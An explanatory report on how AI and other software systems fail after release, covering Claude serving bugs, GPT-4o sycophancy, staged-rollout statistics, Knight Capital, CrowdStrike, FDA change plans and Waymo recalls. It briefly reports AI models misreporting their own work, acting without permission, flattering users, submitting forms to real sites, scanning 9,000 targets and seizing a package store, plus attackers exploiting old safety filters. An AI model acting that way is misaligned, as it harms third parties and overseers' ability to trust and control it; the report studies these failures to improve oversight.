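| Wrong characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | By 2 September | Not published |
| Lost tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

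Few requests were misrouted among customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. In a status notice that Willison (2025) recorded on 9 September, Anthropic described the misrouted share as "a small percentage" and said the impact had grown from 29 August. The 16% figure came out eight days later. Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with high demand.

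Anthropic's engineers normally check a change with benchmarks and safety tests, try it by hand, and release it first to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake. The benchmark results also varied a good deal by chance. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

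Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers people were complaining about. The company did not propose to relax these limits, but it promised to run quality tests continuously on the live servers, which can find a faulty server without anyone reading a customer's text. It also promised to build tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

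### What a version consists of

Claude Sonnet 4 was the same trained model throughout August, but its answers changed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts prompts, safety policies, memory, tools and monitoring as parts of a deployed system, along with the model. The software that serves the model belongs on that list too. A version of the system is the exact state of all these parts at one time, and a fault in any of them can look to the user like a worse model.

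| Part | Example of a fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o's flattery | Return to the earlier model |
| Instructions | A length limit that made Claude Code worse at coding | Remove the limit |
| Filters | Fable 5's first biology classifier, which blocked ordinary health questions | Retrain the classifier |
| Tools | Forms that Claude submitted to real websites during tests | Cut off web access |
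| Memory | Claude Code's repeated deletion of the model's earlier reasoning | Correct the code |
| Serving software | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Correct the routing |

An order to "roll back Claude" would therefore have been too vague in August 2025, because even with an older model restored, the requests would still have gone to the wrong servers. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's instructions because that was quick, but the tendency to flatter remained in the model until the company replaced it.

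Changing one part can also expose a fault in another, as the removal of the December workaround did. Natanzi and Tang recommend that logs include the model version, tool inputs and safety decisions as well as the prompts and answers. If engineers also log the type of server, they can compare complaint rates between servers without reading any conversations.

### How many conversations a staged rollout needs

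In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small, random share of users and compares it with the old version on the same measures over the same period. If the new version does worse, the developer stops the rollout, a step that is often automatic in other kinds of software. The comparison needs enough conversations to distinguish a real change from chance.

Suppose 1% of conversations fail with the old version and 1.5% with the new one. In a trial with 1,000 conversations for each version, the developer would expect 10 failures with the old and 15 with the new. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of five. In nearly one such trial in five, the new version would have no more failures than the old one.

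A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed for each version:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)^2

Here *p* is the old failure rate and *q* is the new one. The factor 7.85 gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the two rates are equal. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, *n* is about 7,750, and the developer would expect about 78 failures with the old version and 116 with the new.

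A service with 10 million conversations a day could collect that many in under two hours by giving the new version to 1% of users, but people would need almost 1,300 hours to check both groups at five minutes per conversation. An automated judge is faster, but its errors make the difference between the versions harder to detect. If it missed 20% of failures and wrongly counted 5% of good conversations as failures, the trial would need about 62,000 conversations per version.

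Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20% of the time instead of 1%. When they made up 0.8% of traffic, the overall failure rate would have risen only from 1% to 1.15%, and detecting that would take about 72,000 conversations per version. Engineers comparing the two types of server directly could probably detect the fault with a few dozen conversations from each. Splitting the results by server, model and product is therefore worthwhile.

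OpenAI could not have detected the flattery by adding more users to the GPT-4o trial, because it was not measuring flattery. A larger trial would only have made the company more certain that people liked the new version.

### Changes that build up over several versions

A staged rollout can also miss behavioural drift, a gradual and unintended change in how a model behaves from one version to the next. If each of five updates raises the failure rate by a tenth, the rate goes from 1% to 1.6%, but a trial with 7,750 conversations per version would probably miss each increase. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

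OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175%. OpenAI noticed but was not especially alarmed. With GPT-5.4, staff and users saw another large increase, and the company investigated further.

Users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of its responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other users received. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

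OpenAI applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to the model's other personalities. It probably grew stronger when the company reused the model's own answers as training examples.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them back. The instruction only suppresses the habit in Codex, and removing it from the model requires retraining.

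### Whether the changes helped

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try new models early. It promised to announce even subtle updates.

The clearest evidence that the first promise had an effect came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking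 permission. It was, however, less lazy than its predecessor.

In May 2025, OpenAI had said that it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, but this time a poor result on one helped to block a launch. The 2025 promise may not be the only reason for the change. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had shown how much damage unauthorised actions could do, and OpenAI already had tests for both faults. The case does not show that the company would now catch a fault it had no test for, as with flattery in 2025, and the goblins suggest that it might still need users to point out such a fault.

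Anthropic's changes faced a harder test in spring 2026, when users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed this after 34 days, when users said they preferred better answers. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had done things and repeated itself. Users also seem to have reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.

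The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep most final answers under 100 words and the text between tool calls under 25. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any loss of quality. In a broader set of tests run later, scores on one test fell by 3% for both the new Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company removed the instruction after four days and reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

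Anthropic could immediately rule out the servers and the software that runs the model, perhaps because of the 2025 improvements. Faults there had taken weeks to diagnose the year before. But its tests again failed to reproduce the new problems at first, and many of its own staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Users again provided the evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it.

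Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public build, and it tests every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout. These steps would have given the company a better chance of catching the deletion bug if they had covered sessions left idle for more than an hour. They would have been less likely to prevent the first change, because Anthropic had already seen slightly worse test results with medium reasoning and accepted them in exchange for faster responses.

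## Two failed software releases at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Faulty software updates have been costly in other industries, and two have left detailed public records. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for 45 minutes. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Both companies had tested their software, and Knight had also installed its update in stages.

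### The server that Knight missed

Knight changed its order router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong.

A flag, or yes-or-no setting, on an order made the router use the new code. Knight had reused a flag that once switched on Power Peg, an old function that the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. If switched on again, Power Peg would send orders without stopping.

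From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers each day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. The staged installation could not expose the mistake because the programme that used the flag had not started. A test order to one random server would have had a one in eight chance of finding the fault, while comparing the software on all eight would have been certain to find it.

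At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled", sending 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the function at fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In June 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's staff read their alert but let the run continue.

When trading opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades. Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. If each server received the same number of orders, eight times as many orders now went to servers running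 Power Peg.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its trades also moved prices, so some investors overpaid and others got a bargain. Within a year, Knight's parent company had merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display account limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have stopped the router almost immediately.

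### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule, or rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires their controls to check each order before it reaches the market and reject any that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that exceed set limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

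The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it remains responsible for those checks. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight's staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they complied. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying. In their reviews, the staff never considered what would happen if the router failed. Most of the controls checked orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch orders that the router created by mistake.

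Knight could have found this gap after an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) case, the agency's first under the rule, without admitting or denying most of the findings. Setting good limits remains difficult. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of findings from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports that some firms still set unreasonable limits or fail to document why their limits are reasonable.

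### The missing input at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can detect most of what happens but a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends out new versions of the program separately from content updates, which are small files that describe new patterns of attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a program version released that February. One of its new functions compared activity on the computer with patterns that had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. For months this did no harm, because the last field of every pattern was a wildcard, which matches any value, so the program never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field.

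On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific match in field 21. The program tried to read past the end of its list of values, which crashed Windows. A checking tool should have rejected the file, but it was also written as if the program supplied 21 values. The four patterns released in March and April had worked, but they had not tested field 21, just as Knight's staged installation had not tested the flag.

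CrowdStrike released new versions of the program first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates had no such stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company designed them to respond to new threats "at operational speed", and it trusted the checking tool, an earlier stress test and the previous successful releases. CrowdStrike also stresses that these files are configuration data and not code, but that is a poor reason to skip a staged rollout, since a data file can crash a computer too. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, it would have affected about 85,000.

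### Why the machines stayed down

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but a crashed machine could not download the correction. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a machine could crash again before anyone could repair it remotely.

At first, someone usually had to start each computer in safe mode, delete the file and restart. Microsoft warned that machines with its BitLocker disk encryption might also need an administrator to type in a recovery key. In Dark Reading's *Sprawling CrowdStrike Incident Mitigation Showcases Resilience Gaps*, Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, estimated that a manual repair took about 15 minutes per computer, or four if the machines were close together. At those speeds, repairing 8.5 million machines by hand would take about 570,000 to 2.1 million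 hours of work. The real total was probably lower than the upper figure, because CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, close to the normal level. The outage affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. It grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and left people without access to banking and healthcare services. Delta Air Lines was still struggling about five days later, according to InformationWeek's *CrowdStrike Aftermath*.

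### What has changed since 2024

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also changed how it releases content updates.

| | Program versions in 2024 | Content updates on 19 July 2024 | Content updates since |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipients | CrowdStrike's staff, then early adopters | Any online Windows machine with a recent program version | A small test group, then wider groups in turn |
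| Customer's choice | The latest version or one of the two before it | No comparable choice | A schedule for each group of machines, or a fixed version |
| Main checks | Automated and manual tests | The faulty checking tool | Tests of every new pattern, then measurements at each stage |

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode automatically. The company also holds more frequent and more demanding resilience exercises. These changes address the causes of the outage, but CrowdStrike does not say how many faulty updates the new stages have stopped, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

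Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, monitor them and test their own response to incidents, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told CRN that "if you can’t meet the resiliency requirements, you can’t be a partner" (*Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*).

Microsoft also built a way to repair Windows machines remotely when they cannot start. Microsoft says the feature is off on the Pro and Enterprise editions until an administrator enables it. Many of the machines that crashed in 2024 belonged to businesses, so the computers most likely to need this repair may not have it switched on.

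The most basic change, letting security products do more of their work outside the kernel, is still under way. Microsoft's *What's next*, published on 17 November 2026, announced the general release of a platform that allows this. Falcon is due to support it in early 2027, but CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" its kernel protection, so part of Falcon will apparently stay in the kernel.

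### Staged rollout of a safety filter

A new AI safety filter is much like one of CrowdStrike's content updates, because the provider can change it separately from the model and often has to do so quickly. The classifier that Anthropic built for Fable's return in July 2026 flagged more harmless coding requests than the previous one.

A staged rollout is a good way to find this kind of fault. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day and applies a new filter to 1% of them. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions instead of 0.1%, the provider will see about 500 false flags a day in that group instead of 100, and staff can stop the rollout within hours.

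It is much worse at finding a filter that misses attacks. If 1 session in 100,000 is harmful, the same group will contain about one harmful session a day. The filter could miss every attack for a week and the numbers would still look normal. The provider therefore has to test the detection rate before the rollout starts, using planted attacks that include cases earlier tests left out. For the same reason, CrowdStrike now tests every field with non-wildcard criteria.

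Releasing a new filter in stages also helps attackers. While 99% of users still have the old filter, an attacker with several accounts can use one that has it. One alternative is to record the new filter's flags on all traffic without acting on them, as Anthropic did in December 2025. This lets the developer measure false alarms without interrupting anyone, but attackers can still exploit the old filter's weakness until the trial ends.

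When attackers are already using a jailbreak, the developer can shorten the trial but rarely has a good reason to skip it. In one hour, the service in this example would have about 417,000 sessions, and the faulty filter would flag about 2,100 harmless ones instead of about 420, a large enough difference to reveal the fault.

### Limits outside the model

A trading limit works well because it measures the risk directly. An order that would take a firm $1 million over its limit would expose the firm to $1 million more than it agreed to risk. Some limits on AI agents can work the same way. Software can cap how much money an agent spends, how many emails it sends, how many files it deletes or how many outside computers it contacts.

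A network rule limiting Anthropic's research model to ten outside addresses would have stopped its 9,000-target scan almost immediately, whether or not the model thought the targets were real.

The limit has to be placed where the agent cannot change it and after the last component that can make a mistake. Knight's controls did not meet the second condition. OpenAI's agents showed why the first matters when they took control of the package store that connected them to other parts of the network. For an agent that buys things, a spending limit works better in the payment system than in the agent's instructions.

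Brokers are starting to face this problem. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports FINRA's guidance that AI agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach.

The money at risk in a trade can be measured and capped, but a harmful answer has no natural quantity to limit. A provider can set a threshold on a classifier's score, but the score only estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful, and an attacker can lower it by rewording the request. Limits on quantity also do little against a single harmful act. Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police through one website form, so any limit above zero would have allowed it.

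### When to halt automatically

Knight lost about $10 million for every minute the fault ran. Its technicians had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so they kept looking for the cause while the losses grew. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing tests would have been too slow for Knight, which lost about $300 million every 30 minutes on average. If damage builds up faster than people can respond, software has to stop the system before people investigate.

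An automatic halt needs a signal that is rarely wrong. Crashes, error rates and spending limits are suitable, but a classifier's flags often aren't. In the first section's example, fewer than 1 in 100 flags were correct, so a service that halted at every flag would hardly ever run. An attacker could also shut the service down for everyone by sending forbidden requests.

It therefore makes sense to halt as little as possible. The provider can stop one task or one account, or end the rollout of one update, and leave everyone else's service running. Stopping a whole model is sometimes necessary, but it can affect many uninvolved customers, as the Fable withdrawal in June 2026 did.

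A provider also needs to decide what happens when a guardrail breaks. Falcon crashed the computers it was meant to protect. If an AI safety classifier stops working, the provider can block every request, which causes an outage, or let every request through, which removes the protection. It can also send every request to the fallback model while engineers repair the classifier.

### Rollback and control over timing

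Knight's attempted rollback failed because it restored the old code while new orders still carried the reused flag. Disconnecting the router or rejecting the flagged orders would have been safer. AI systems have similar dependencies. For example, Anthropic's first-stage filter uses the activations of a particular model, so its scores could be unreliable if engineers restored an older model but kept the newer filter. Rehearsing the rollback on a copy of the whole system, with realistic traffic, should reveal such a mismatch before an emergency.

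AI providers can reverse a bad release much more easily than CrowdStrike could, because their models mostly run on servers they control. Nobody has to visit millions of computers, and OpenAI returned ChatGPT to its earlier model in about a day. But a rollback does not undo what an agent has already done, such as sending emails or deleting files, so the provider also needs records of the agent's actions and a way to repair the damage.

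Letting customers decide when to install updates works less well for AI than for security software. A hospital can now try a CrowdStrike update on a few unimportant computers before installing it on the rest, and if the hospital waits too long, it mainly puts itself and its patients at risk. A business that has built a product around one version of an AI model has an equally good reason to test a new version first. But if customers could delay a new safety filter, attackers would keep the old one and use the model to harm other people.

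A sensible division would let customers choose, within reason, when to adopt a new model, while the provider keeps control of the filters, as a broker must keep control of its financial limits. The market access rule's exception for other registered brokers is a useful precedent for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which sends flags to the customer. In both cases, an organisation that knows more about the people involved does some of the checking. Under the market access rule, however, the broker remains responsible if that organisation fails to do it.

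## Medical devices and driverless cars after approval

Companies that sell medical software in the United States often have less freedom to change it than Knight Capital had with its order router, which it could change without asking a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated use, and the company normally has to submit a new application for a significant change. This is a problem for companies that want to retrain an AI model every few months. Driverless cars also run on software that changes often, and regulators oversee them mainly through crash reports, product recalls and limits on permits.

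### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a device in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance contains recommendations and is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. A separate draft from August 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI, according to King & Spalding.

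A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. The software detects 92% of collapsed lungs and has a false-positive rate of 6%, and the company wants to retrain it twice a year.

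| Part of the plan | What it might contain in this example |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retraining on images from more hospitals, for the same disease, patients and users |
| Testing protocol | How staff collect and label images; a test on images the model has never seen; a detection rate of at least 88% and a false-positive rate of at most 8%; steps for release and rollback |
| Impact assessment | Possible harms, such as more missed cases on older scanners, and how the tests would reveal them |

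The company can release a retrained version if it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one. The company would need a new application for the device to read children's X-rays, even if the model read them well, because that would be a different intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart in the guidance for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

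The limits mean little unless the test is large enough. A standard formula gives the number of images of collapsed lungs that the company needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the expected detection rate and *m* is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a rate of 92% and a margin of four percentage points, *n* is about 177. But if a tenth of those images came from an older type of scanner, that group would have only about 18 images and a margin of about 13 points. The new version could be much worse on the older scanners and still pass. A good protocol therefore sets a minimum number of images for each important group.

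It should also limit the number of attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tests 20 such versions independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

### Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions

The FDA also requires reports of harm after a device is on the market. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline drops to five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer.

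These duties work best when somebody can see the fault, as with a pump that stops. If the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist may find it a little later and not consider the miss a fault, because nobody promised the software would find every case.

Suppose 10,000 patients with collapsed lungs have X-rays in a year, and the software's detection rate falls from 92% to 85% because hospitals have bought new scanners. The software now misses 1,500 cases instead of 800. The 700 extra misses look the same as the expected ones, so hospitals might report very few of them. To notice the decline, someone has to compare the software's results with the final diagnoses for a sample of patients. With the formula used earlier for staged rollouts, that would take about 320 confirmed cases from before the decline and 320 from after it.

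Reports of individual accidents are seriously limited as a way to monitor AI devices, because many of the devices' faults are changes in an error rate rather than single breakdowns. Accident reports therefore cannot replace checks on real patients after each release, but a change plan can help if its protocol includes those checks.

### Crash reports for driverless cars

A crash is much easier to notice than a missed diagnosis. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies named in its order to report crashes involving automated driving. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect that June. It covers a crash if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

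A company that operates driverless cars has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. These include crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, and crashes with less damage in which the driverless car hit something. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

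The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day the company hears of it, even if the source is a news story or a lawsuit and the company has not confirmed the facts. The rule is worth copying for AI systems because a company can't gain time by investigating slowly, and it can correct its report later.

The 2025 amendment lightened the reporting duties, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. Consumer Reports objected that the amendment did little about companies that underreport crashes. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that compliance takes the companies a combined 19,208 hours a year. The agency declined to require reports of near-misses because they would add to this work.

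Crash reports don't cover near-misses, so a car can drive through a closed lane full of construction equipment and not appear in them if it hits nothing. A separate law requires manufacturers to report safety defects, whether or not anyone has crashed. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to report defects under that law repeatedly in 2026.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

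In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, and on 8 June a more senior board decided to recall 3,871 cars.

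In most car recalls, the manufacturer writes to owners, who then take their cars to a garage. Waymo owns all its cars, so it updated the software on every one between 16 and 29 June without sending letters. The cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

The fault came back in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the closed-lane incidents.

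On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers both of Waymo's permits, one for carrying the public and one for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (listed in Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving itself within a day, but this time it kept its cars on the freeways through the eight earlier incidents until the DMV acted.

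Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. These and Waymo's earlier recalls show how broadly the term "recall" is used.

| Recall | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Software update in late 2025; most violations came after it |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Cars could enter flooded roads | None when filed; Waymo had already tightened its weather limits and updated its maps |
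| Construction zones, June 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Software update in June; new incidents by October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | None when filed; cars stay off freeways |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Cars could respond wrongly to officers directing traffic | Software update finished on 6 November, before filing |

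A recall can protect people without a fix. Keeping cars off the freeway prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, and passengers lose only the faster route. The school-bus recall included a fix but may have protected people less. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that Waymo's own monitoring found the first incident, in September 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars in November 2026 to determine whether the update had failed. A company can finish installing a repair without solving the problem, so a regulator needs to count incidents after the update as well as updated cars.

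KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. To show with 95% confidence, for example, that its cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters with a closed lane, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters in a row without a failure. It could collect many of these in simulation or with a safety driver, although a simulation may omit the unusual arrangement of cones that causes the next incident. If the cars rarely encounter such closures, a faulty fix can go unnoticed for months.

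### A permit that a state can narrow

California could leave Waymo's city service running because a regulator can restrict part of the company's permission to drive without withdrawing all of it. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) require a manufacturer to declare its "operational design domain", meaning the places and conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. A regulator can then remove freeways from the domain.

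In 2023, cars belonging to another company, Cruise, blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. A California State Assembly paper says the state's only formal tool at the time was to suspend or revoke the whole permit. Under newer rules, emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, and a company whose cars ignore it can have its permit restricted or suspended, Sierra Daily News reports.

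The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 restricted who could use the model, although the concern was about its use in cybersecurity. A limit on cybersecurity work alone would have been closer to California's freeway ban, but harder to enforce than that ban, because a car's location shows whether it is on a freeway, while a classifier can only estimate whether a request to repair code is really an attack.

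### Counting crashes per mile

Waymo has a good safety record on city streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers.

The human rate includes an estimate of crashes that people never report to the police. Without that estimate, the rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The choice of benchmark also affects the results for individual cities. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own crash rates in the two cities are fairly similar. Most of the difference comes from the much higher human crash rate in San Francisco.

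The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. The agreement with Waymo's figure is encouraging, although both studies depend on mileage Waymo supplied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt.

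To get these numbers, the institute's researchers read the reports one by one and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and it works reasonably well for that. But comparing companies also requires mileage, since 20 crashes are alarming after one million miles and much less so after 100 million.

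This evidence does not show whether Waymo's cars are safe on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and the institute's study covered a period when the driverless cars did not use them. An overall average can also hide a specific fault, since a fleet may crash far less often than human drivers and still handle construction zones badly. A useful measure of that fault is the number of errors per closure the cars encounter.

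### What is missing for general-purpose models

X-ray programs and driverless cars have stated uses. Their makers can count scans or miles, and when something goes wrong, investigators can usually tell which product was involved. None of this is true of a model like Fable or GPT-6 Astra. One customer may use it both to answer a tax question and to repair software, and its developer cannot list every use in an application for approval.

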